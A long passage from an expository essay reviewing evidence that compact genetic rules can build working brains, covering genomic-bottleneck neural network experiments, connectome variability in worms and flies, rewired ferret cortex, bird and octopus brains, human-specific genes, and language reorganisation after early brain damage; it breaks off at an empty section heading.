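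The first version barely compressed the weights. It needed nine genes to match the 93% accuracy of a simple trained digit classifier, and the tables then held 90% as many numbers as the weights, because X had a separate entry for every gene in every neuron. In a second version, each gene was most active at one point on a grid of neurons and less active farther away, so three numbers described it, however many neurons there were. With this encoding, a larger digit network scored over 80% with about 155 adjustable numbers, a compression of about 4,000-fold.

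Part of this success is due to the task. Barabási and colleagues also built the weights from an arbitrary random table and a few adjustable numbers, with no biology involved, and for the larger network this did about as well at the same size. Recognising digits evidently needs few adjustable numbers under quite different encodings, so a high compression ratio on digits is weak evidence about genes in particular.

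Their experiment on learning is more informative. They selected rules whose networks could learn quickly, rather than rules whose networks performed well at birth. The test used Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. The network saw one example of each of five characters, made two small adjustments to its weights, and then had to classify new examples.

An ordinary network prepared in the same way reached 89.5%. Generated networks reached 89.3% at 25-fold compression and 83.2% at 1,000-fold. Unlike the ordinary network, they did not get worse when preparation went on too long. A small genome can therefore encode a readiness to learn, which is closer to what a human genome would have to do.

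### Leaving the wiring to chance

Both of these methods turn one genome into exactly one network. Lachi, Huang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, add the randomness of real development. They sort neurons into types, and for each pair of types the genome gives an average connection strength and a spread. Each connection then gets its own random value:

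W_ab ~ Normal(μ_ij, σ²_ij)

Here neuron a is of type i, neuron b is of type j, μ_ij is the average strength and σ_ij is the spread.

The earlier deterministic method did better than the new method's random wiring on digits and CIFAR-10 when compression was mild, but worse when compression was strong. Lachi and colleagues suggest that randomness may therefore be especially useful in large brains. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness, because only the new method sorts neurons into types.

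Random wiring also reduced performance. Even with no compression, when there were as many types as neurons, the randomly wired network earned only about 75% of an ordinary trained network's reward on a simulated ant task and about 45% on HalfCheetah. Performance dropped quickly once there were only about 16 types.

The researchers then drew 100 networks from a single genome. The networks differed considerably in how well they controlled the ant, and those that did well with normal legs tended to do well with longer ones (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match). With a simulated four-legged robot, skill on rough ground was almost unrelated to skill on stairs (a correlation of 0.065). Some networks were good at one and poor at the other, although they all came from the same genome.

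In the ant task, the sampled networks also scored better on average than a "mean network", in which every connection had exactly its average strength. This is less surprising given that training had scored only sampled networks, but it shows that a genome need not describe one ideal wiring diagram from which individuals depart by accident. These simulations are an artificial counterpart to step 3 of the argument from a small genome, because one set of rules produced many different networks that could do the task, though not equally well.

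### Simulating growth

None of these methods includes growth. *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (2024) distinguishes encodings that go from genome to network in a single step from those that simulate development over time. The second kind mostly uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update based on their neighbours' states. These encodings are closer to what Hiesinger means when he says that the information in DNA unfolds only through growth.

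A model called CONGA (Connectome-Generating, AI-Generating Algorithm) applies this approach to a real brain. Its developers trained a cellular automaton to reproduce data on where nerve fibres run in the mouse brain, then compared its internal states with measured gene activity at the same places. It reproduced the wiring better than a simple linear model without growth, but only when the automaton was small. This suggests that a compact growth program can capture some of the layout of a mammal's brain. Because the automaton was trained to reproduce wiring, the result does not show that the generated network could do what a mouse brain does.

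*Structure as computation* (2026) describes a network of 85 neurons and 200,400 synapses produced by developmental rules. It recognised digits no better than chance at first, but reached 89 to 94% accuracy after one pass through the training pictures. The simple classifier that Barabási and colleagues used for comparison reached 93% with ordinary training and no developmental rules, so the network's accuracy alone does not show that the grown structure helped.

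### The distance to a brain

In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Koulakov estimates that the wiring of the human cortex can hold about 280 terabytes of information, so fitting that information into the genome would require compressing it 400,000-fold. The highest compression ratios in these experiments, around 4,000, are about 100 times lower.

The shortfall may matter less than it seems, because a human genome does not have to encode an educated adult's brain. Larger networks may also be easier to compress. Each neuron in a p-network of N neurons needs a label of only log₂ N binary digits, so Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible g-network grows only in proportion to log N. But that is only the size needed to distinguish the neurons, and how much larger the g-network would have to be depends on how regular the useful wiring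 is.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much regular wiring can help. The network reads a stream of ones and zeros and must compute properties of the last few digits, such as whether they contain an odd number of ones. For each additional digit it must remember, the network gains another copy of the same module of 20 to 80 neurons. A g-network generates only the connections between modules.

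When the researchers trained those connections directly, the number of adjustable values grew with every added module. With the g-network, it stayed nearly constant, even for tasks that required remembering 40 digits. In networks with smaller modules, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better. The output connections still had to be trained, so the experiment tested how compactly rules can describe a network, not what the network can do before training.

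The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limit on these experiments than the compression ratio. The networks classify small pictures, play simple video games, control simulated bodies or remember short strings of digits, and each needs a genome made for its kind of task. The experiments support a modest version of step 5, that short rules can specify working networks in a computer, but they are not direct evidence that rules of a similar size could produce a system that learns the whole range of human tasks.

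### Gradient descent and evolution

In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, what a p-network learns during its "lifetime" directly changes the genome it passes on. They call this a form of Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired, and describe it as "biologically unrealistic". A mouse that learns a maze does not pass on that knowledge through its DNA. They argue that the overall effect still resembles Darwinian evolution because of the Baldwin effect, in which selection can gradually make a behaviour innate if learning it quickly helps animals survive.

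Barabási and colleagues avoid copying learned weights into the genome, but they also use gradients to work out how to change each rule to reduce errors. Natural selection works without that information and can only keep the variants that happen to do better. *Neuroevolution insights into biological neural computation* (Miikkulainen, 2025) reviews neuroevolution, which comes closer to natural selection by using methods such as genetic algorithms to construct networks. Hamidi and colleagues leave evolutionary training of their g-network to future work.

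Researchers found these genomes with gradient descent, which limits what the experiments can show about the origin of brains. Blind selection might take vastly longer to find rules that gradient descent finds in 500 rounds. The search method doesn't affect whether the genomes work, though, and engineers can use gradients whether or not evolution could. The objection is therefore weaker against building an intelligent machine from compact rules than against using the experiments as a model of how the human genome evolved.

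## How much animal brains can differ and still work

If step 3 of the argument from a small genome is right, living brains must be able to differ and still work, as Lachi and colleagues' simulated networks did. Biologists can test this more directly in animals than in people, because they can raise genetically identical animals in the same surroundings, map their brains synapse by synapse, or surgically redirect the growth of a newborn's brain.

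### Genetically identical worms

The worm *C. elegans* should have fixed wiring if any animal does. Zador calculated that its genome is large enough to list all its connections, so a shortage of DNA cannot explain any differences in wiring between genetically identical worms.

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, looked for such differences in eight worms from one inbred strain. The worms ate the same bacteria and grew at the same temperature. Six were larvae of various ages and two were adults. The researchers cut each brain into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced every neuron and synapse.

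The researchers counted two cells as connected if at least one synapse joined them, and compared each connection across the eight worms. Some connections were present in every worm and kept the same relative strength. Others became stronger or weaker with age in a consistent way. The rest, which the researchers call variable, appeared in only some worms, with no trend.

About 43% of the connections in the adult brain were variable. These were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each against 6.6 for the stable ones, so they accounted for only 16% of all synapses. Zador's statement that worms of one strain have largely the same wiring is therefore fair about synapses, but much less so about which cells connect.

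The overall layout of the brain hardly varied. The shapes and relative positions of the nerve fibres were mostly in place when a worm hatched, and most later synapses formed where two fibres already touched. Connections from motor neurons varied least and those from modulatory neurons varied most, perhaps because modulatory neurons release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, so their synapses don't need to be placed as precisely.

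The study included only two adults, so it gives a rough figure for how much adult worms differ, and the researchers had to separate individual differences from the effects of age. Even so, it shows at the level of single connections that the worm's genome does not determine one exact wiring diagram.

### Chance wiring and behaviour in flies

Linneweber et al. (2020) tested whether individual fruit flies behaved differently, which Witvliet and colleagues did not do for worms. The study focused on a group of cells in the visual system called the dorsal cluster neurons. The wiring of these cells differs between the left and right sides of the brain, by an amount that varies from fly to fly and is not inherited.

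The researchers watched freely walking flies orient towards a visual object. Flies with more asymmetrical wiring oriented better. Silencing the neurons removed the link between wiring and behaviour, and making the wiring more asymmetrical improved the flies' orientation. Each fly also kept its own way of walking over time, although the flies were genetically alike.

Random variation in development can therefore affect how well an animal performs. A fly with symmetrical wiring can still walk towards an object, but less accurately than flies with less symmetrical wiring. In this case, the brain still works, but how well it works depends partly on luck.

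Larger departures from the usual plan also occur. According to *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain*, about 95% of ordinary flies have a set of neurons that sends fibres to a structure on the right side of the brain only. In the other 5%, the fibres go to both sides. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* describes rarer cases found among more than 6,000 fly brains, including one brain with two copies of a neuron that normally occurs once in each hemisphere.

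Some circuits vary much less than others. *Inter-individual stereotypy of the Platynereis larval visual connectome* mentions a circuit for rolling over in fly larvae that had reproducible connections in two individuals. It also cites considerable variation in the finer connections of fly motor neurons that repeat from one body segment to the next. Those neurons were in the same animal, so neither genes nor upbringing can explain the differences.

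### Robustness

Brains can tolerate accidents like these because development is robust, meaning that it tends to reach a working result despite disturbances. This robustness comes largely from feedback. What happens at one stage of growth affects what happens next, so later growth can partly correct an early error. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast because it responds to the temperature it measures.

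One of the unusual fly brains contains a likely example. A neuron that normally stays on one side of the brain had sent its fibre across to the other side, where it still reached the correct target area. The fibre could have found the target by responding to chemical signals around it, as long as both halves of the brain carry the same signals, but it could not have done so by following a fixed list of turns.

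About 90% of an adult worm's neurons belong to left-right pairs that match in position, shape and connections. Witvliet and colleagues found that some of these pairs had unequal connections at hatching, and that new synapses made them more alike during the first larval stage. This may be another correction, though the researchers suggest that worms simply hatch before this part of the wiring is complete.

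In mammals, neural activity also provides feedback. The young brain forms more synapses than it will keep, then removes some as it develops. Worms rarely remove connections, so this method is not universal. Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag stress in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (2020) that the process continues in people for 15 years or more after birth, which gives the physical and social world a long time to influence the result.

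Feedback helps explain how a small genome can be enough to build a working brain. The genome doesn't need a separate correction for every possible accident, because one rule that responds to the actual state of the tissue can handle accidents that never happened to the animal's ancestors, though only by using the tissue that is there.

In *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys*, Burke, Kupers and Ptito (2012) describe removing the entire left cerebral hemisphere from eight infant vervet monkeys, with a median age of nine weeks, and from two adults. The monkeys later seemed to behave normally in their social groups, although losing the left hemisphere makes a monkey blind or nearly blind on its right side.

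Age at surgery affected how much sight returned. When a piece of fruit appeared 15 degrees to the right of centre, the three monkeys tested from the infant group looked towards it 53% of the time. They did so 16% of the time at 45 degrees and never beyond that. The adult group never looked towards food on that side.

Recovery of movement was less consistent. Monkeys in both groups dragged the right hand in about 90% of arm movements. For two years after surgery, the infant group could not walk upright along a horizontal bar, but the adults could. A younger brain can therefore reorganise more in some respects but not in all. The tests covered sight, movement and sensitivity to temperature, so they are only indirect evidence about intelligence.

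### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Surgery can also change the input to a brain region without removing the region. Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Neuroscientists used to think that each sensory area of the cortex was permanently tied to one sense, so activity in the auditory cortex would always produce a sensation of sound. In an account of Sarah Pallas's research, Georgia State University compares this to the flashes of light people see when they press gently on a closed eyelid.

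Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested the idea by directing signals from ferrets' eyes to their auditory cortex. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on the ferrets one day after birth, before fibres from the thalamus had grown into the cortex. They destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that normally receives fibres from the eyes, and cut the auditory fibres leading to the thalamus.

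Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which still sent its own fibres to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex therefore received visual signals through its ordinary connections. The researchers examined the ferrets once they were adults. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes similar surgery on newborn hamsters, and a version that sends fibres from the eyes to the part of the thalamus that handles touch.

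#### Maps in the rewired cortex

The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of pitch, from low to high. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets instead contained a two-dimensional map of the retina.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a more specialised feature of the visual cortex. Many cells there respond best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that prefer the same angle lie close together. Regions that prefer different angles meet at certain points, like the blades of a toy pinwheel. The researchers showed the ferrets striped patterns at various angles and measured the light reflected from the surface of the cortex, which changes slightly with neural activity. They also recorded from individual cells.

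The cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective for angle as cells in a normal visual cortex. They also formed a map with pinwheels, but its regions were larger and less regular, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets did not respond to the patterns.

The new input also changed the wiring within the cortex. When the researchers injected a dye at one point to trace long-range connections, they found an average of 12 patches of connected cells in both the rewired cortex and normal visual cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in the rewired cortex were larger than those in normal visual cortex but smaller than those in normal auditory cortex. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than the visual cortex.

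#### What the ferrets could do

To test whether rewired ferrets could use the map of visual signals to see, Pallas and Laurie von Melchner, also working with Sur, trained them to respond one way to light and another way to sound. They then presented light in a part of the visual field where only the rewired pathway could detect it. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for light, not the one for sound.

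Two further operations confirmed that the ferrets were using the rewired pathway. *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that the ferrets could still identify lights after researchers damaged the usual visual relay in the thalamus, but not after they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The paper argues that this area probably had not acquired a new function, since detecting a light does not require cells that respond selectively to particular angles.

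The rewired ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but they saw less detail than normal ferrets. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (Mallatt and Feinberg, 2021) explains why the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro therefore reject the experiment as an example of multiple realisability, in which the same mental capacity arises from different physical structures. They require the capacity to really be the same, and the ferrets' vision was worse. Mallatt and Feinberg disagree with them about several other cases but accept their conclusion about this one.

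But the auditory cortex may not be the cause of the poorer vision. According to Sharma and colleagues, most of the fibres that reached it came from a different class of retinal cell from those that supply the visual cortex. Even a perfect substitute for the visual cortex might perform worse with different input. Burke and colleagues also cite an experiment in which rewired hamsters distinguished visual patterns as well as normal hamsters did. That result counts against the objection for this task, although a loss of fine detail could go unnoticed if the patterns were coarse.

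Visual input gave the auditory cortex some of the organisation of visual cortex, so the experiment is not a clear case of two different structures doing the same job. This limitation matters more for the argument from a small genome. The experiment still shows that development does not permanently assign this area to hearing, which fits the idea that the neocortex contains many copies of a general-purpose learning circuit. However, all of that circuit's cells and learning mechanisms were still those of a ferret.

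Polger and Shapiro also reject a well-known experiment on owl monkeys as evidence that different brain areas can perform the same function. Researchers cut the nerve from the palm side of the thumb and index finger, and the area of cortex that had handled touch there began to respond to the backs of the same fingers. Polger and Shapiro say that the area had taken on a new function, so no function had stayed the same. Mallatt and Feinberg reply that touch on the back of the fingers had stayed the same and now used an additional area. Both descriptions are accurate, so the two sides disagree only about which capacity to compare.

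### Birds

Birds are a better test of whether different brain structures can support similar abilities, because their brains differ from those of mammals naturally rather than through surgery. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, although birds lack the six-layered neocortex found in mammals.

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 350 million years ago and had a small, simple pallium, the part of the brain that became the cortex in mammals. Mallatt and Feinberg describe how the pallium then expanded separately in the two lines. In mammals, most of it became a sheet with six thin layers. In birds, the comparable cells form clusters and thick bands, many of them in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a structure that mammals lack. The two brains look so different that biologists took over a century to work out which parts correspond.

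These parts are also in different positions. A mammal's prefrontal cortex, which is important for complex thought, is at the front of the brain. The area with a similar role in birds, the nidopallium caudolaterale, is at the back of the pallium.

In one experiment, crows reported whether they had seen something, a skill already known in monkeys, and researchers found single neurons whose activity marked what the birds perceived. Mallatt and Feinberg were especially impressed by this experiment and use it as evidence that crows are conscious. It also supports a simpler conclusion about intelligence, that a crow can perceive something and respond in a way it has learned without a layered cortex.

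#### Whether the circuits are really different

Polger and Shapiro argue that the difference between bird and mammal brains is superficial. They rely on the work of the neuroscientist Harvey Karten, who found the same basic circuit in both. One type of neuron receives signals from outside the pallium, a second passes them on within it, and a third sends signals out. If that circuit produces the abilities they share, birds and mammals have the same mechanism in a different arrangement.

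Mallatt and Feinberg agree that birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor, but think it is too simple to explain higher abilities. The lamprey, a jawless fish with a tiny brain, has it too. The circuits differ in their details. In birds, the neurons in the middle of the circuit send more signals back to the neurons that receive the input. Some of these input neurons also connect directly to the striatum, a region that helps select movements.

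The two brains do share some more advanced features, such as columns of fibres running outwards through the pallium and other fibres that link distant areas. Mallatt and Feinberg think these features evolved separately, because birds' closest living reptile relatives lack them.

That supports the argument from a small genome by suggesting that six layers are not essential to the abilities that birds and mammals share. But it also limits the argument, because if evolution repeatedly arrives at similar solutions, there may be few designs that work. In a 2004 book, Shapiro argued that a mental capacity can have only a "handful" of physical forms, not hundreds or thousands. He compared it to removing the cork from a wine bottle, which any device must do by pulling, pushing, sucking or twisting.

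Wiring is one such constraint. Long nerve fibres use space and energy, so natural selection favours brains in which most connections are short and neurons form local groups, or modules. Mallatt and Feinberg cite computer simulations in which the arrangement whose wiring used the fewest resources was also modular. An artificial system might face similar pressures if its connections used many resources, but its needs may differ from an animal's.

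### Octopuses

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are even more distantly related to humans. Mallatt and Feinberg report that the last common ancestor of vertebrates and these molluscs had no brain. Both lines still evolved large brains with regions for memory, and eyes that focus an image through a single lens. In octopuses and their relatives, memory depends on the frontal and vertical lobes, which are in different places from the memory regions of a vertebrate brain.

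Mallatt and Feinberg give an example in which the physical difference is easy to calculate. Squid and fish both escape from predators using unusually fast nerve fibres. The speed V of a signal along a fibre follows the relation

V ∝ (1/C) × √(d / 4RₘRᵢ)

where d is the fibre's diameter, C is the capacitance of its membrane (its capacity to store charge), Rₘ is the membrane's electrical resistance, and Rᵢ is the resistance of the fluid inside.

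The squid's fibres have a very large diameter d, 1 to 1.5 mm compared with 0.04 to 0.09 mm in the fish, which alone would make its signals about three to six times faster. The fish's fibres are instead wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulating material. If n wrappings act like n extra layers of membrane, they divide the capacitance C by about n and multiply the membrane resistance Rₘ by about n, so the speed increases by a factor of about √n. About twenty wrappings would therefore increase speed as much as making the fibre twenty times thicker.

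The example of a fast escape shows that a change in one physical property can make up for a change in another. But escaping is much simpler than problem-solving, and nobody can yet write a similar equation for reasoning or memory.

All these animals still think with neurons, which are living cells. The most distant case Mallatt and Feinberg mention is the comb jelly, a sea animal whose neurons evolved separately from those of every other animal and use a different set of chemical signals.

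### The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

No other species has reached human-level intelligence. Crows and octopuses can show that very different brains produce particular abilities, but not that such brains can produce the full human range. The changes that separated the human brain from those of other primates are more relevant to that question, because they indicate how much evolution had to add to an existing primate brain.

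Changeux and colleagues argue that most of what is distinctive about the human brain follows from its size. They cite counts of at least 87 billion neurons in a human brain, 6.4 billion in a macaque's and 3.3 billion in a squirrel monkey's. Each hemisphere of the human cortex has about nine times the surface area of a macaque's.

Such an increase does not necessarily require many genetic instructions. The cells that produce neurons first multiply by dividing into two cells of the same kind, so each extra round of division doubles their number. Four extra rounds would multiply it by 16, more than enough to account for the difference between macaques and humans if everything else stayed the same. The difference did not necessarily arise this way, but a small change in the timing of development could have a very large effect.

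Size also changes how a brain is organised. Connecting each neuron in a large brain to the same proportion of the others as in a small brain would take far too much wiring, so connections become sparser and the brain divides into more modules. The number of cortical areas also rises slowly, from 129 in one macaque map to more than 180 in a human one. Changeux and colleagues suggest that these changes, together with a long childhood and a rich culture, produced language and other human abilities.

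They call this a "working hypothesis" and say many parts of it are speculative. Much of what researchers know about connections in the human brain comes from scans that detect them only indirectly, or from studies of other animals. Brain size is also only part of their explanation, which gives an important role to the slow maturing of the human brain and to changes in the upper layers of the cortex.

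#### Human-specific genes

The protein-coding DNA of humans and chimpanzees is 99% identical, according to *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, a 2026 review by Song, Greenberg and colleagues. About 100 genes were duplicated in the human lineage. Around ten of the new copies are active, present in every human genome examined, and free of common variants that would cut their proteins short.

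Several genes that arose by duplication affect the brain. ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL influence the production of neurons and may have helped to enlarge the human brain. SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C, both copies of the gene SRGAP2, affect how the branches of a neuron form and mature, and may have lengthened the time human neurons take to develop. Copying a gene is a small change to a genome, and in these cases it seems to have adjusted the brain's size and the timing of its development while keeping the existing design.

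An experiment on monkeys gives some evidence that changes of this sort can affect cognition. Changeux and colleagues report that neurons seemed to mature later in rhesus monkeys with extra activity from the human version of MCPH1, a gene that regulates brain size. The monkeys also had relatively more grey matter and better working memory, though they did not become anything like human.

Other changes concern communication. Researchers have put the human versions of two genes, FOXP2 and NOVA1, into mice, which then made different sounds from ordinary mice. Song and colleagues think these genetic changes may have contributed to human speech. Changeux and colleagues warn against calling FOXP2 a "language gene", because most such genes are among the many that build any primate brain.

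#### Human cell types

Surveys of cell types also suggest that evolution mostly adjusted existing types. Song and colleagues report that a small number of the brain's cell types seem to exist only in primates, but most are the same in mice and humans and occur in similar proportions. The differences are mainly inside the cells. Within particular types, researchers have found thousands of genes whose activity has a pattern unique to humans, although most of these differences probably don't affect how the brain works.

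This makes it unlikely that human intelligence depends on a large set of cells that no other animal has, but the cells humans share with other animals may still be necessary. If humans reached their present intelligence by enlarging and adjusting a primate brain, they kept nearly everything in it, and any of that might be essential.

#### How many changes mattered

Researchers don't yet know whether the important changes were few. Most of the DNA differences between humans and other species lie outside genes, where they can alter when and where a gene is active. Researchers have looked for the important ones in stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other animals but changed unusually fast in humans. The first searches found 3,171 of these human accelerated regions, while two recent searches found 312 and 1,674. The counts differ because the searches compared different species and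 used different definitions.

Only some of these regions have a measurable effect. In one experiment, researchers deleted 409 accelerated regions from neural stem cells one at a time, and 15 of the deletions changed how the cells multiplied. In another, researchers tested 6,358 places where humans have lost DNA that other mammals kept, and 20 affected gene activity in stem cells. These numbers may be too low, because another stretch of DNA can often take over when one stops working, and each experiment looked for only one kind of effect.

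The clearest success concerns a DNA region called HARE5. Researchers put the human version into mice and swapped the human and chimpanzee versions in cultured cells. They found that HARE5 controls a gene called FZD8 in the cells that produce neurons, and that the human version lets those cells produce more neurons. This probably contributed to the larger human brain.

HARE5 is one of only a handful of cases where researchers have definitively linked a human-specific change outside the genes to a physical effect. Song and colleagues consider it an open question whether a given human trait evolved through a few changes with large effects or many with small ones. The "small set" of regulatory changes that Changeux and colleagues propose is therefore plausible for brain size, where researchers have found some of the genes involved, but unproven for reasoning and language.

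## People who think and speak with unusual brains

Animal experiments can show that a brain still works after a drastic change, but the evidence that it can still support reasoning and speech comes from people who were born without part of the brain or lost it early in life. In most adults, language depends mainly on areas in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. Damage to these areas often causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to speak or to understand speech, but some people who never had these areas speak normally.

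### A woman without a left temporal lobe

In February 2016, a 54-year-old woman emailed a neuroscientist at MIT with the subject line "I have an interesting brain". Researchers call her EG. She lacks most of her left temporal lobe, probably since birth, and found out at 25, when doctors scanned her brain while treating her for depression. Healthcare professionals have told her that she should have seizures and no more than a fifth-grade vocabulary. But she has a graduate degree, and she learned Russian well enough to dream in it.

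*Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) reports that she got 90% of the items right on a vocabulary test and 99% on a grammar test. She scored 97.6 on a set of tests for aphasia, where a score below 93.8 would suggest the condition. A short intelligence test put her at the 98th percentile for verbal ability, the 79th for non-verbal ability and the 93rd overall. Her only complaint about her language was that she is a "terrible speller".

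The researchers also scanned EG with functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They looked for areas that responded more strongly when she read sentences than when she read lists of made-up words. Her right hemisphere responded much as the left hemisphere did in 145 other people.

EG's left frontal lobe is intact, so it could in principle have developed its usual language areas. It showed no response to language in either of two sessions three years apart, although it did respond when she did arithmetic. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that the frontal language areas develop only if there are temporal language areas for them to connect to. EG's whole language network developed in the right hemisphere, rather than partly in the healthy tissue nearest the gap.

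### A girl without a left hemisphere

*Language development and brain reorganization in a child* (Asaridou, Demir-Lira and colleagues, 2020) describes a more extreme case, a girl (C1) studied from the age of 14 months to 14 years. An artery that supplies the left side of the brain had closed before she was born, and she has no left cerebral hemisphere. Her cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is normal. Damage of this kind probably happens before synapses start to form, so the connections in her right hemisphere would have grown with no left hemisphere to connect to.

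The researchers compared her with up to 64 typically developing children on each test.

| Skill | C1's results |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Below the 25th percentile at 13 of 16 time points |
| Grammar | Within the middle half of the group at 14 of 17 time points |
| Reading comprehension | Below the 25th percentile on 3 of 7 measures, above the 75th on 2 |
| Reading single words | Above the 75th percentile at 6 of 16 time points |
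| Handling the sounds of speech | Above the 75th percentile every time |

At two and a half, her vocabulary was far behind other children's, but by four and a half it was average by the test's published norms. She also did better than most of the group at calculation and at remembering strings of digits, and about as well as the others at non-verbal reasoning.

C1's right hand is weak, and as a baby she could not see the right half of her visual field. Her younger brother, who has both hemispheres, scored higher on vocabulary, grammar and reading comprehension. Since they grew up in the same family, she might have done better in these areas with a whole brain. She also had a lot of help, including speech therapy from age two and a half until fourth grade.

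The scans showed that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres joining the frontal and temporal language areas, was unusually large in her right hemisphere. Asaridou and colleagues suggest that it helped compensate for the missing hemisphere. However, her brother's was also unusually large, so the trait may partly run in the family.

### Language in the cerebellum

The cerebellum is best known for controlling movement, but parts of it respond to language. Each half connects mainly with the opposite side of the cortex, so these responses are usually stronger on the right. Many neuroscientists think the cerebellum acquires its specialised areas through those connections. If that is true, the right half of the cerebellum should not respond to language in a person whose left cortex has no language areas.

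Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026), in *The cerebellum specializes for language*, tested this prediction in both EG and C1. They measured which side dominated with the index

LI = (L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the average strengths of the language response in the left and right halves. The index runs from −1, when the response is entirely on the right, to 1, when it is entirely on the left. EG scored 0.28, compared with an average of −0.12 among 74 other adults. Her cerebellum had switched sides along with her cortex.

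But the right half of her cerebellum also responded to language. One region there responded strongly to sentences but not to a demanding spatial memory test. In C1, who has no left cortex, the pattern of responses in the right half of the cerebellum closely resembled the usual pattern (a correlation of 0.72).

Wang and colleagues think the cerebellum partly organises itself, perhaps using signals that reach it directly from the hearing pathways. They cannot exclude another explanation, because some fibres may connect each half of the cerebellum to the cortex on the same side. The evidence from C1 is also less specific, because the researchers compared her responses to spoken stories with her responses to no stories, so some of what they measured may reflect hearing in general. If Wang and colleagues are right, part of the usual layout for language can appear even when its usual source of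 input is missing, which suggests that this part is innate.

### Strokes around birth

Two people could be exceptions, but strokes around the time of birth are common enough for researchers to study groups of people who had them. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Newborn Babies Who Suffered Stroke Regain Language Function in Opposite Side* gives a rate of at least 1 in 4,000 babies.

In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues tested 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a medium to large stroke in the left hemisphere around birth. The strokes had damaged areas that normally process sentences. The researchers compared them with 12 of their healthy siblings.

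In the scanner, the participants heard descriptions such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the description was correct. The stroke group got 95% right and their siblings 97%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The right hemisphere dominated during the task in 14 of the 15 people in the stroke group. The exception was one of the two people with the smallest areas of damage.

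Outside the scanner, the stroke group and the siblings took four tests of grammar and comprehension. They differed significantly on only one, an easy test on which the stroke group scored 98% and the siblings 99.7%. The two groups did equally well on sentences with one clause nested inside another, which even the siblings sometimes got wrong.

With groups this small, a lack of significant differences does not show that the groups were equal. A comparison of 15 people with 12 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least a little over one standard deviation, or about 16 points on an IQ scale. The results rule out anything like adult aphasia, but a modest disadvantage could have gone unnoticed.

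Newport and colleagues also deliberately chose tests that required little memory or problem-solving. Like many children who have had an early stroke, the participants thought a little more slowly and held slightly less in short-term memory. Their normal scores are therefore evidence about language, not intelligence as a whole.

#### Where language goes

In nearly every participant, language occupied the areas of the right hemisphere that mirror the usual ones on the left. Many participants still had healthy tissue on the left that might have supported part of the language network, but, as in EG, the network usually developed as a whole on the right instead of splitting between the hemispheres.

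The right hemisphere normally processes the emotion in a speaker's voice. In *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2024) examined how it accommodates both this ability and language after an early stroke. They scanned 13 people who had had early strokes and 11 siblings. To estimate how much the two areas would overlap if language simply moved across, they flipped the siblings' left-sided language activity onto the right. The actual overlap in the stroke group was smaller. The two abilities had taken up neighbouring areas, each about as large as usual. This layout differs from the one in the siblings' brains, but the tasks were too easy to reveal whether sharing a hemisphere impaired either ability.

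One explanation for the move is that language starts out in both hemispheres and gradually settles on the left. Ozernov-Palchik, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, tested this by scanning 273 children aged 4 to 16 and 107 adults. The left hemisphere was already as dominant in four-year-olds as in adults. Newborns could be different, since nobody in the study was younger than four, but the right hemisphere can evidently take over language without both sides being equal throughout childhood.

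#### Less successful outcomes

Other studies report worse results. According to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*, people who had damage to one hemisphere, left or right, during childhood or adolescence scored below healthy people on language, even if they did not have epilepsy. The study also cites broad evidence that damage around birth can impair language, though epilepsy may account for some of this.

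Language does not always move to the undamaged side of the brain. *An Individualized Approach to Neuroplasticity After Early Unilateral Brain Damage* describes patients whose language stayed on the damaged side or used both sides. Newport and colleagues think some of the disagreement between studies comes from mixing different injuries. Many earlier studies included children with damage deep in the brain that had largely spared the language areas of the cortex, so language was less likely to move.

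After a large stroke, it may be better for language to shift to the right hemisphere. In *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children*, children whose language pathways had shifted further to the right tended to have better language. This is only a correlation, and a right hemisphere that was healthier to begin with could explain both the shift and the better language.

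### Removing or disconnecting a hemisphere

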